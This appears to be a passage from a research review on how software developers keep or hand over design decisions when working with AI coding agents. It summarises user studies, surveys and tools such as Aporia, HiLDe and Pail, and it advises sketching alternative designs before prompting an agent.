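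### Similar tasks with Copilot and with an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a copilot with a more autonomous agent. Twenty students who used GitHub Copilot every week but had never used a coding agent worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent. With Copilot, they asked for code in a chat panel but ran it and set up the software themselves. OpenHands, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, could edit files, run commands and browse the web on its own.

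Each participant did the same type of task with both tools: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, or fixing a bug in one. The researchers chose tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Participant's time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

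The differences in correct solutions (p = 0.02) and participants' time (p = 0.01) were both statistically significant. But the times cover only correct solutions, about five with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The 12.5 minutes also exclude time spent waiting for the agent, which one participant complained was "just kind of sitting there".

55% of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than OpenHands's, though the overall preference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The researchers did not test how well participants understood the output. One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Another had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

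Chen and colleagues collected recordings, finished code, ratings and written comments, but did not measure how many alternatives participants considered. They acknowledge that the predefined tasks left out much of the planning in software development. They suggest that agents are good at supporting "exploration", but their evidence is that participants completed tasks they could not have done before, which is different from trying several solutions.

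The experiment would have been a weak test of narrowing in any case, because with both tools participants usually pasted the task description into the chat and let the AI write the first version. Some tasks, such as making a file reader accept commands in lower case, also left little room for different designs.

### Who writes the first plan

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* observed 13 sessions, which show more about design because the developers brought their own tasks. Two developers were only debugging. The other 11 controlled the design in some way: eight wrote the plan themselves, one asked the agent to polish a plan he had written, and two revised a plan the agent had drafted.

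Nine of the 11 therefore started from a plan of their own. They were more like the pilots who sketched their own routes than those who saw the computer's route first. They also let the agent do only a little at a time. Two of the plans had 70 or more steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at once.

The researchers recorded who controlled the plan but not how many designs the developer considered. Someone who writes the plan may be attached to their own first idea, as the design students who saw no example were. The sessions also lasted only 45 minutes, and people may plan more carefully when researchers are watching.

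Developers can also work less carefully. The same paper cites Chou and colleagues, who analysed livestreams of vibe coding and found that people could show design fixation. Some kept sending the same prompt in the hope of a better result, which Chou and colleagues call "dice rolling". Repeating a prompt produces more attempts but not necessarily more designs, since agents often make the same choice again.

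Developers can also use planning with an agent to settle on one design quickly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, call this joint planning "co-planning". They interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because a problem "could be solved in thousands of ways" and the agent would switch between solutions. Another said that when there are several approaches, "I tell what is the correct approach".

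Telling the agent which approach is correct is sensible, because a project that mixes several designs is hard to maintain. If one part of the export feature assumes a nightly file and another assumes a background job, the result may be worse than either design alone. But the developer needs to compare the approaches first, and the interviews do not show how often developers did so.

Developers may also trust a plan too much once they have agreed to it. Several interviewees judged the agent's work partly by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. But an agent may not follow its plan. With the bookmark manager, the agent planned a shared data access layer and then mostly bypassed it.

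### Opinions on high-level planning

Huang and colleagues, who ran the 13 sessions, also surveyed 99 other developers with at least three years of professional experience. They asked which tasks the developers preferred to do with and without agents, then counted how many answers called each task suitable or unsuitable for an agent.

| Task for an agent | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
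| Brainstorming | 11 | 5 |
| Exploring alternatives or experimenting | 7 | 0 |
| Planning a single feature | 6 | 3 |
| High-level plans, such as architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Choosing technologies | 1 | 4 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These counts cover only what people happened to mention, so they don't measure how many people held each view. Most of the 99 gave no opinion on high-level planning, and only seven mentioned exploring alternatives or experimenting.

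The split over high-level planning (13 to 23) may also be smaller than it looks, because people meant different things by the term. One developer preferred not to use agents for high-level planning but said they "help me avoid blind spots", with a lot of back-and-forth. Another refused to use them for system design at all. In an observed session, a developer asked the agent to challenge his own proposal. These developers could all agree that an agent should not choose the architecture alone and still disagree about whether it is worth consulting.

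The seven favourable mentions of exploring alternatives are also hard to interpret, because the category includes "throwaway demos", which a developer can build without comparing alternatives. A developer with the export problem could compare designs by asking for rough versions of both the nightly report and the background job, then trying each with a large customer's data. The survey does not show whether anyone worked this way.

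The respondents were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most developers, because the researchers found them through AI-related projects on GitHub. They also described the agents of 2025. Huang and colleagues note that the tools have improved since and that planning with an agent may suit people who have practised it.

### How much autonomy developers give

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports ratings from 203 developers of how independently their agents worked on 11 kinds of activity. The developers answered in August and September 2026, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Of those who rated planning, 34% reported high autonomy (a 4 or 5), the lowest share for any activity. Testing had the highest share, at 53%.

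Individual developers differed much more than these averages suggest. Some closely supervised even testing, while 13% let agents plan independently. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.1% for average differences between activities.

The activity may still matter a lot to a particular developer. The remaining 70.3% of the variation fits neither category, and some of it may come from developers who each make different exceptions. If one developer delegates tests but not plans, and another does the reverse, the difference between the activities disappears in the average.

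Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, studied the autonomy developers were willing to accept, which may differ from what they grant in practice. They analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they did and did not want AI. Three language models placed each answer on a five-level scale, and two researchers checked a sample:

1. The AI has no role.
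2. The AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. The AI does the work, but it takes effect only when the developer approves it.
4. The AI decides and acts unless the developer stops it.
5. The AI decides and acts alone.

The median answer was level 3 for all work combined and level 2 for design and planning. The odds of accepting a higher level were 58% lower for design and planning than for development work such as coding and fixing bugs. One developer wrote that AI "can support but shouldn't lead" in design, because a mistake there could derail a whole project.

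This result seems to give the activity more weight than the survey of 203 developers did, but the two results are compatible. In both, design or planning received less autonomy than most other work. In the Microsoft analysis too, differences between individuals were larger than differences between types of task. Task type and the attitudes and traits the researchers measured together explained 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding the remaining differences between individuals raised this to 49%.

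Difficulty may have the opposite effect. Developers were somewhat more willing to let the AI make decisions without their approval when they found a task mentally demanding (odds ratio 1.20), and less willing when they identified strongly with the task (odds ratio 0.78). A developer who enjoys system design may therefore keep a hard design decision, while one who finds such work exhausting may delegate it. Both effects are small, and the survey cannot show what caused them.

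### What developers correct and what they say they do

The 203 developers gave similar reasons for interrupting an agent. The most common was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

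The second reason for intervening comes closest to rejecting a design, since these developers don't accept an approach just because it works. But a background job that works might never prompt them to intervene. Even when they reject an approach, they may replace it with the first alternative that comes to mind.

Developers also wanted agents to ask them more questions, with 57% wanting an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. People who had corrected misunderstandings wanted this more often than others (66% compared with 40%). Pausing would help only if the agent recognised that "stop large exports from failing" leaves the design open.

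All of these figures rely on developers' own reports, which can be quite wrong. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 experienced open-source developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. This shows that experienced developers can misjudge how AI affects their own work. However, the experiment used tools from early 2025 and measured speed, so it does not show that developers misjudge their control over design.

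Accounts of how closely developers watch agents also differ. In the 2026 survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched the output, and mostly glanced at it when they did. They gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Both groups described their own habits, and neither study checked them against recordings.

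### Approving an action and choosing a design

The survey of 203 developers asked how often they approved an agent's requests for permission without close review, across seven types of action, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and accessing the internet. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

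Developers who reviewed code closely were therefore not clearly more careful when approving the agent's actions as it wrote the code. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a familiar command in a test environment needs little thought. The researchers treat approval without close review as a habit, not necessarily a mistake.

None of the seven types of action is a design decision, although an action can depend on one. For example, an agent building a background job might ask to install a queue library. The developer carefully checks that the library is safe and the command harmless, then approves. The approval also moves the project towards a background job, but the permission request does not mention the alternative of a nightly schedule, which would need a different library or none.

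An approval request sometimes makes the developer think about the design, as it did for the two observed developers who refused to let the agent install libraries.

Similarly, a developer's place on the five-level scale shows who has the final say but little about how many options that person has seen. At level 3, the developer officially makes the decision because nothing takes effect without approval, but the agent can choose the background job, build it and present the finished code for a yes or no. At level 2, the agent only makes suggestions, but it may suggest just one design.

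Frequent requests may also lead people to approve without thinking. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, a report on a discussion among software architects, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) describe "fly-by approval", in which people confirm an agent's requests as thoughtlessly as they dismiss cookie banners. This is their interpretation of the discussion, and they did not measure it. They count fly-by approval among the causes of "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of people's understanding of their own system.

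The survey of 203 developers gives some support to the concern about understanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A developer who does this may not know what design they have accepted, let alone what the alternatives were.

### The work that remains after delegation

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied what people still do when an agent writes the code. They watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to diagram their way of working. The researchers identified seven stages from the sessions and diagrams. The examples in the last column apply the stages to the export feature.

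| Stage | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and often the approach | Decides whether yesterday's figures will do |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work | Notices it reading the code for the email queue |
| Wait | Does something else | Plans another feature |
| Review | Compares the result with what they wanted | Tries to download a very large report |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Asks for links that expire |
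| Manual fix | Corrects something by hand | Renames the job |
| Update assets | Records instructions for future tasks | Adds a rule that jobs must be safe to run twice |

Before the developers drew their diagrams, the researchers showed them an older model of how people supervise machines. The researchers acknowledge that this may have anchored how the developers divided their work.

Developers can most easily consider a second design during planning. They often revised a plan several times before any code existed, sometimes with suggestions or criticism from an AI. If they noticed a fundamental problem while watching the agent, they stopped it and went back to planning.

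Once the agent had finished, developers who were dissatisfied with the result usually told the agent what to correct or corrected it themselves, then reviewed it again. The framework has no direct path from reviewing a finished result to a new plan for the same task. Developers can throw the work away, but this was evidently not a regular enough step to appear in the framework.

A review can also miss design decisions that nobody wrote down. One participant said a plan cannot capture all his intentions, so the agent fills in the rest "by guessing", and he sees the guesses only when he reviews the result. This helps explain how developers can say they control the design while Konrad and colleagues (cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*) argue that agents make architectural decisions nobody reviews. Developers may keep the decisions they recognise and leave others to the agent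 without realising it.

Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026, most in communities devoted to Claude Code and Codex. Several practices described there give the developer more control over the design. Some people gave the agent a diagram or pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) to fill in. One person still wrote the code for "tricky architectural decisions" by hand, because this forced them to think through the consequences for the whole system.

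Other practices mainly enforce a design the developer has already chosen. People listed the files an agent could change, or checked that it had built what was in the plan "instead of sneaking in extra work". These checks help prevent unwanted changes, but an agent that faithfully builds a poor design will also pass them.

A few people used agents to question the plan. One asked two models to write plans from similar prompts, had each add the other's good ideas to its own plan, and let the model with the better plan merge them. This gives the developer a second proposal before any code is written, though two models may well propose the same design. In another arrangement, one model wrote the plan and a second criticised it until they agreed. This could expose errors without producing an alternative.

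The discussions contain many claims that a good plan saves work later, including one that agents could then run for days without interruption. These claims come from individual experiences, and the researchers chose the discussions with the most material on supervision. They recommend further studies on whether more planning reduces later corrections.

### Asking for alternatives while keeping the decision

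Microsoft developers have described fairly precisely what help they would like with design. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to open questions from a July 2025 survey of 860 developers. The 448 developers in the analysis of accepted autonomy seem to come from the same survey, since both papers report 8,000 invitations and 1,193 responses. The papers' agreement that people should keep design decisions is therefore not independent confirmation.

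Of the 223 developers who gave substantial answers about design and planning, about 62 (27.8%) wanted a design partner that would help them explore alternatives. The researchers combined their answers into a description of an "architecture studio" that would propose several architectures that differ in important ways, compare their advantages and disadvantages, and record why the developer considered or dropped each one. It would also ask questions when missing information could affect the design.

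For the export feature, such a tool might first prompt the developer to say whether yesterday's figures are acceptable. It could then compare a nightly report with a background job, taking into account the team's existing servers and earlier decisions. If the developer rejected the nightly report because customers need today's sales, the tool would record that reason. The team could reconsider the nightly report if customers' needs changed.

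The developers doubted whether AI could do this well. One expected it to "fall back to using the same known pattern" regardless of the project, which fits the measurements of agents' default choices. Another did not trust AI with design because it makes things up. Many wanted to make the final decision themselves, partly because they would be responsible for it.

Slightly more developers wanted help turning a finished design into tasks, estimates and schedules (30.5%) than wanted help exploring alternatives. Another 20.6% wanted a tool that looks for risks and gaps in a proposed design. Such a tool could improve the background job, as the five rounds of review did, without leading the developer to consider another design.

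The detailed description is also the researchers' synthesis, so not all 62 developers necessarily asked for several architectures and a record of rejected options. Developers also may not use everything they ask for. When Felder and colleagues gave developers plans that listed rejected alternatives, they did not try to redirect the design more often.

The 22 participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion, held at a conference in July 2026, favoured a similar division of work. They broadly agreed that AI can generate and assess options, while people should make architectural decisions and be responsible for the results. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 12 had academic jobs and only five rated themselves as proficient or expert architects. The report therefore reflects the views of an interested community more than those of architects in general.

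They judged how much human attention a decision needs by how uncertain it is and how hard it would be to change. By this standard, the name of the export job needs little attention, while the choice between a background job and direct access to the data needs a lot. The agent's permission requests do not reflect this standard, because a design that is hard to change can be implemented entirely with harmless commands.

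One participant worried about what the report calls "solution space blindness", in which an architect who accepts a working proposal from an AI without studying the problem may never find out what else was possible. The participant said such an architect would still have delivered a proper solution, but said, "I'm just not brilliant anymore." The group did not resolve how much this matters. Its preferred division of work does not remove the problem, because an architect can make every decision and still not know which options the agent left out.

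## Aporia, an agent that asks the developer for design decisions

The research tool Aporia, presented in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, is an agent that asks the developer about open design choices before it writes any code. In this method, called decision-oriented programming, the developer and the agent communicate through a list of separate decisions instead of a long plan or chat. Each decision comes with tests that check whether the code follows it.

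### From a goal to questions, decisions and tests

Aporia is an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. It runs three copies of Claude Code, which write the questions, the tests and the feature itself. A session has six steps:

1. The developer types a goal, such as restricting who can see the details of a paper.
2. Aporia generates yes-or-no questions about how the feature should behave, and shows five at a time. The developer can open a question to see an argument for each answer and links to the relevant code.
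3. The developer answers yes or no, with an optional comment, or dismisses the question.
4. Each answer becomes an entry in an editable list called the Decision Bank. The developer can also add decisions that Aporia did not ask about.
5. Aporia writes a set of tests for each decision.
6. When the developer is satisfied with the list, Aporia writes the code and runs the tests on it.

Early versions asked for written answers, but people in trial runs found this too demanding.

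The researchers illustrate the method with Nikos, a fictional conference organiser building a website for reviewing papers. Aporia asks him, "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The question reminds him that he wants double-blind review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote the paper either. He answers yes and adds a comment about double-blind review.

An ordinary planning agent gives Nikos a long plan. In one line, the agent specifies that reviewers' identities are hidden from authors, which amounts to single-blind review. Nikos approves the plan without noticing that he could have chosen double-blind review. Checking the plan for errors would not have helped him, because single-blind review isn't an error.

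Aporia's question makes Nikos stop and think at the right point, but it doesn't mention double-blind review either. He thinks of that option because he already knows about it. An organiser who had never heard of it could answer yes and end up with the same single-blind system.

### A comparison with Claude Code

The researchers tested Aporia with 14 programmers: two undergraduates, six graduate students and six professionals. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, and the researchers varied the order of tools and tasks. Claude Code also asked questions, but only occasionally.

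Participants extended a working conference website. In one task, they decided who could see what on a paper's page. In the other, they gave organisers a filtered and ranked list of possible reviewers. The researchers deliberately left many choices open in both tasks.

Afterwards, without access to the code or the website, participants described the rules they had implemented. The researchers split each description into individual policies, such as whether authors can see who is reviewing their paper, and compared these with what the code did.

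| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described policies that matched the code | 94% | 88% | < 0.001 |
| Described policies that conflicted with the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | < 0.001 |
| Policies in the code that the participant did not describe | 1.71 | 2.57 | 0.12 |

Reported workload did not differ significantly on any of the five scales, which included mental demand, effort and frustration. Answering Aporia's questions apparently did not feel like much extra work.

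### What counted as a decision

Participants made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code (95% confidence interval 2.69 to 3.32). They made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to the agent's questions.

With Aporia, each question a participant answered and each decision they added counted as one decision. With Claude Code, the researchers split participants' messages and their answers to the agent's questions into decisions of similar size, which they acknowledge involved some judgement.

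Aporia's format makes a higher decision count likely. Under this method, a participant who reads a plan, agrees with 20 choices in it and approves it would apparently not be counted as making 20 decisions, because the participant never wrote the choices down. If Aporia asks about the same 20 choices, 20 clicks on "yes" count as 20 decisions. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

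Some of the extra decisions clearly involved thought. Another participant would have stopped after five or six, but Aporia kept producing questions that seemed worth considering. The count doesn't separate these decisions from the careless ones.

Twenty careful decisions can all concern the same design, as the five rounds of review did in the export example. Asking whether yesterday's figures are recent enough would add only one decision, but the answer could lead to a different design.

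Aporia is better suited to details than to overall structure. The decisions it asks for are small, mostly independent choices about behaviour, and the researchers note that it can capture only what a test can check. This leaves out questions such as how hard a queue would be to maintain.

A yes-or-no question about a mechanism presents only one design. If Aporia asks whether the export should use the existing email queue, a developer can answer "no", but the question doesn't suggest an alternative. A yes-or-no question about what customers need can leave several designs open.

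The study therefore shows that participants expressed more choices, but not that they compared more designs. Unlike Saghi and colleagues, the researchers did not count distinct ideas, and nobody judged whether the finished features were better.

### Whether participants understood their code better

The researchers interpret the lower rate of conflicts as evidence that participants had a more accurate mental model of their code. After adjusting for the task and the order, they estimate that the risk of a conflict was 79% lower with Aporia. The absolute difference is more modest, since participants described about 11 policies with either tool and on average got roughly half a policy wrong with Aporia and one and a quarter with Claude Code. The analysis, as described, treats policies from the same person as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

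A conflict can occur even when the participant understood the design. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the PDF of a paper. This participant may have understood the intended rule and missed a bug. Aporia wrote tests for every decision and ran them on the code, while Claude Code wrote tests for only five participants. Some of the improvement may therefore come from code that followed the decisions more closely, rather than from better understanding. Participants seldom studied the tests, and 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with them.

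The number of policies participants left out is more relevant to unnoticed choices. One participant, for example, did not mention that the code listed reviewers alphabetically. Participants left out fewer policies with Aporia, but the difference could be due to chance. A real improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of 14, and people may also leave out a policy they know about.

Participants also rated how confident they were that the code did what they intended, before and after a guided review in which they listed important decisions, said who had made them and described the policies. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.70 when participants used Aporia (p = 0.005) and 0.26 when they used Claude Code (p = 0.37). The researchers suggest that Aporia users had already thought about their designs, so the review gave them less reason to change their minds.

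This is plausible but hard to establish from the correlations. They show whether the same people remained the most confident, not whether their confidence was justified. If everyone had lost the same amount of confidence, the correlation would have been perfect. The gap between the two correlations is also uncertain, since a rough test that treats them as coming from separate groups gives p = 0.16.

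Participants' comments during the review are more persuasive. Seven of them expressed doubts while describing what they had built with Claude Code, and the researchers saw nothing similar with Aporia. One of the seven said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

### When the agent chooses the questions

Nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia raised points they had not thought of. One estimated that they would have missed at least five of their decisions without it. Another had never used a conference system and at first assumed that the administrators reviewed all the papers. Answering questions helped this participant rethink the problem and realise that almost anyone could be a reviewer, and that being an administrator was a separate role.

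But the agent also decides what to ask, which can narrow the developer's attention in a new way. A developer who has answered 20 questions about links and emails may feel they have covered the whole design, even if no question covered yesterday's figures. One participant trusted the process because the questions kept matching their own ideas: "It seems to be doing what I would have done anyway." Such agreement can't reveal an option that both the developer and the agent have missed.

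Developers can add their own decisions to the list, which helps if they already know what is missing. The researchers recognise that the agent may fail to ask valuable questions, and they leave finding those questions to future work.

The information that comes with a question can also influence the answer. When Aporia pointed out that the existing code allowed only three reviewers per paper, one participant kept the limit but said they would normally have answered no. Following the existing code may have been the right choice, but the email queue in the export example could similarly influence a developer before they have asked whether the feature needs a queue.

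Agents do not always find the important questions. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and let them ask up to five questions per task. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 found only 15% of the key questions, although 59% of the questions it asked were key ones, so asking too few questions was a bigger problem than asking poor ones.

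Their method, CONTRA, raised the share found to 37%. It generates many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. It then writes three programs for each answer to a remaining question and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if the two answers lead to consistently different output on at least one input. During the conversation, CONTRA also drops questions that earlier answers made unnecessary.

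This is a sensible way to avoid pointless questions, but it is designed for unclear requirements rather than competing designs. Two programs with very different structures can produce the same file, and CONTRA would then discard the question of which structure to use.

More recent agents can do much better when instructed to clarify the task first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that questioned a simulated client before building software for 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on a test of what the client wanted, and its software passed all the acceptance tests in 67% of the tasks. However, the simulated client knew the complete requirements, while real customers may never have considered, for example, whether they need today's sales. The agents were also free to choose the software's internal structure, so a high score is weak evidence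 that they would have discussed it with the client.

Commercial agents now ask for decisions as well. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes a tool in Claude Code that shows the user questions with several possible answers and pauses the agent until the user responds. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude uses the tool when a task has several valid approaches, especially in plan mode. The tool can offer a background job and a nightly schedule as answers to the same question, which Aporia's yes-or-no format can't do, but the agent still chooses which answers to list.

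Many participants said they would prefer Aporia's method for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent for small edits or clear goals. Three participants found it hard to change direction once they had started, because Aporia gave them little help with revising the goal.

### Tools that display alternatives

A tool can also show developers alternatives directly, but *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants which suggest code as the developer types still commonly present a single solution.

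Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tested HiLDe, a tool that shows alternatives within suggested code. A language model writes code one small unit, or token, at a time, assigning probabilities to several possible next tokens at each step. HiLDe highlights places where a different token would significantly change the program. The programmer can open a list of alternatives there, read how they differ and pick one, and the model then rewrites the rest of the code to fit. For example, if the model suggests a weak method for protecting passwords, the list may include a stronger one.

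Eighteen programmers, mostly students, used HiLDe for two short tasks and a standard assistant for two others. The researchers chose tasks in which the model was likely to write insecure code, but did not tell participants to focus on security. Code written with HiLDe had 31% fewer vulnerabilities (2.67 on average, compared with 3.89). Participants took about twice as long to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, but their reported workload did not differ significantly.

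The standard assistant also offered up to five complete versions of the code, but these were often nearly the same. Five participants took the repetition as a sign that the code was correct, and one called the repeated approach "the only true way to do this". Several versions of one design can therefore be worse than a single version, because they look like independent support for it. A developer who asks an agent for four export designs and gets four kinds of background job could make the same mistake.

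HiLDe's list was also incomplete. One task required programmers to keep users from opening files outside a particular folder. Participants often chose an alternative from HiLDe that blocked some of this access, but none of them blocked all of it with HiLDe. One participant blocked all of it with the standard assistant, after looking at outside documentation.

HiLDe's alternatives are also much smaller than what this report calls design options. A developer can make a login system more secure by changing a password function without considering whether the application should handle passwords itself.

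Aporia builds on Pail, an earlier tool that works at a higher level. Pail, presented in *Beyond Code Generation* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues, 2025), combines a chat with a panel that lists design questions, confirmed requirements and decisions the model has made without asking. Each item comes with two or three alternatives, some with notes on their pros and cons, and a button for trying them in the program.

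All 11 people who tested Pail found at least one alternative that they had not considered and that influenced their work. This is more direct evidence than Aporia's count of decisions that developers considered more options. It is still weak, because the researchers encouraged participants to use Pail's features and did not compare it with another tool. Participants might have found new ideas in an ordinary chat too.

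Participants also used the alternatives later than the researchers had hoped. Many spent long stretches adjusting colours, positions and text, and looked for other approaches mainly when they got stuck or didn't know what to do next. Nearly everyone complained of too much information, which is one reason Aporia has a single list of decisions instead of Pail's separate lists.

Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues warn that the alternatives a tool suggests could themselves become anchors. They also found that participants were most willing to answer questions about users and their needs when the agent was not changing the program at the same time. Once participants had something new to try, their attention moved from the questions to the running program.

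## Designing before prompting

A developer can also widen the choice without a special tool, by doing some of the design work before the agent sees the problem. Someone who has already written down two designs has something to compare the agent's proposal with. The steps below combine advice from several practitioners:

1. **Write down the need and the limits.** Describe what users can't do now, what any solution must respect and which facts are still unknown. Leave out mechanisms such as queues.
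2. **Sketch at least two different designs without the agent.** A few lines or a rough diagram is enough for each.
3. **Note what would decide between them**, preferably facts that somebody can check.
4. **Ask the agent for its own designs before showing it yours.** Start a new session and keep the sketches out of the project folder, because the agent may read them there.
5. **Compare all the designs**, then choose one or combine them.

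### The export feature again

For the failing export, the developer writes down what customers need and the limits, including that nobody knows whether yesterday's figures would do.

The application already has a queue for emails, so the developer easily comes up with a first sketch, "background job, email a link". The second sketch takes more effort. At first they think of the same job with a progress bar instead of an email, which changes only a detail. They then look for an assumption both versions share and notice that the work always starts when the customer asks for the file. Without that assumption, the system could prepare the reports overnight.

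The choice between the two depends on how recent the figures must be, so the developer asks the colleague who looks after the large accounts. Suppose most customers would accept yesterday's figures but a few would not.

The developer prompts the agent only at this point, giving it the need and the limits and asking for three designs that differ in when the work happens or who does it, each in two sentences. Short answers may help the agent as well as the reader. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model first lists short titles for its ideas, then changes them to make them differ, and only then writes the ideas out. The reasoning is that a long first idea leaves more text to constrain the ideas that follow.

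The agent might propose the background job, sending rows while the user waits, and letting customers query the data.

| Design | Who proposed it | Suits customers who | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background job | Both | Need today's sales and can wait | Needs retries, storage and email |
| Nightly reports | Developer | Accept yesterday's figures | Builds reports that nobody opens |
| Sending rows while the user waits | Agent | Can keep the browser open | Long downloads can fail |
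| Direct queries | Agent | Want only part of the data | Access rights and database load |

Neither the developer nor the agent thought of all four designs. They agree on the background job, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because both had seen the email queue.

The comparison also suggests a fifth design. Nearly everything in an annual report covers past days, so the system could prepare most of the file overnight and add today's sales when the customer clicks. It would need a way to handle later corrections, such as refunds. The team may decide that the plain background job is simpler, but they would have compared it with an alternative first.

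### Designing things twice

The advice to sketch more than one design is older than coding agents. In *A Philosophy of Software Design, 1st Edition*, the computer scientist John Ousterhout argues that a developer's first idea for structuring a module or system is unlikely to be the best. He recommends considering several options for each major decision, and calls this "design it twice".

His example is the part of a text editor that stores the text of a file. It could let the rest of the editor insert and delete whole lines, single characters or any stretch of text. With whole lines, other code has to split and rejoin them whenever a user cuts half a sentence. With single characters, other code has to loop through them one at a time, which is also slow. Even a developer who sketches only these two designs and rejects both can see that they push work onto the rest of the editor, and can use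 that shared weakness to arrive at the design that handles any stretch of text.

Ousterhout advises choosing approaches that are "radically different from each other", even when only one seems reasonable. He estimates that comparing alternatives for a small module takes an hour or two, while building it takes days or weeks. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, says in his review of Ousterhout's *A Philosophy of Software Design* that he was giving the same advice well before he read the book.

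In a later interview with Orosz, summarised in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Philosophy of Software Design* (2025), Ousterhout compared AI coding tools to "tactical tornadoes", programmers who work fast and leave new problems behind. He thought the tools could not replace high-level design, which might matter more as people produced more code.

The engineer Shayon Mukherjee applies a similar idea to AI in *Pitfalls of premature closure with LLM assisted coding* (2025). Premature closure is a medical term for settling on an initial diagnosis without considering reasonable alternatives. In Mukherjee's example, a developer asks why an application is slow, and the assistant suggests a database index, with tidy code for adding it. The index would probably help, but the real fault may be that the program sends a separate query for every item in a list, and the index would hide this.

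Mukherjee suspects that better models make the problem worse, because a good answer doesn't prompt people to keep looking the way an obviously flawed one does. As a possible remedy, Mukherjee has been exploring problems alone before consulting the AI. This might take a few hours instead of 30 minutes.

Birgitta Böckeler, a technologist at Thoughtworks, gives a similar warning in *Learnings from two years of using AI tools for software engineering* (2025), a guest article for Orosz's newsletter. She writes that people can find it harder to think of alternatives after an AI has presented a solution they had not yet thought about. She adds that AI can also reduce existing anchoring, for example when a team is modernising a system it has grown used to.

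The same article recommends planning with the AI before coding and giving it concrete instructions, down to the name of a new database field. This advice is consistent with designing first only if the developer has already chosen a design.

### Plan mode and specification tools

Plan mode also puts planning before coding, but the agent usually writes the plan. If the developer types the export problem straight into plan mode, the agent's proposal is easy to reject because no code exists yet, but it is still the first design the developer sees.

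Specification-driven tools produce more documents but don't ensure that developers consider more than one design. Amazon's Kiro produces three documents for each feature, covering requirements, design and tasks. In *From chat to specs*, a post on Kiro's own blog, Yanchuleff presents this process as a cure for assistants that start coding before they understand the request and then need repeated correction. A written specification can prevent such misunderstandings, but even one that records the request perfectly may contain only one design.

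In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes trying three of these tools in September 2025. When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. GitHub's spec-kit generated so many repetitive files that she would rather have reviewed code. Its agent once treated its own notes on a project's existing classes as a new specification and built duplicates. Tessl, still in private beta, was an experiment in having people edit only the specification, but repeated runs from the same specification produced different code.

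These tools change quickly, and some of the faults may already be fixed. Developers will probably still have a lot to read, though, and one who has just checked eight files for consistency may not want to ask for another design.

A developer can design first with either kind of tool. They can sketch and compare the export designs on paper, then give the chosen one to Kiro or plan mode to work out in detail.

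Some developers have the agent question them before it plans. In *How I delegate the work, not my judgment*, an August 2026 post on the software company Depot's blog, Scholten describes two add-ons that do this. One reads the relevant code and documentation, then asks about the plan one question at a time, and it can point out where the developer's assumptions conflict with the code. Scholten's main concern is that developers lose understanding when they delegate. After investigating a problem by hand, they knew why the system worked as it did and which alternatives they had considered, but they don't learn this from reading a finished change. Questions can restore some of that knowledge, but sketching also makes the developer come up with the alternatives.

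### Sketching with an image generator

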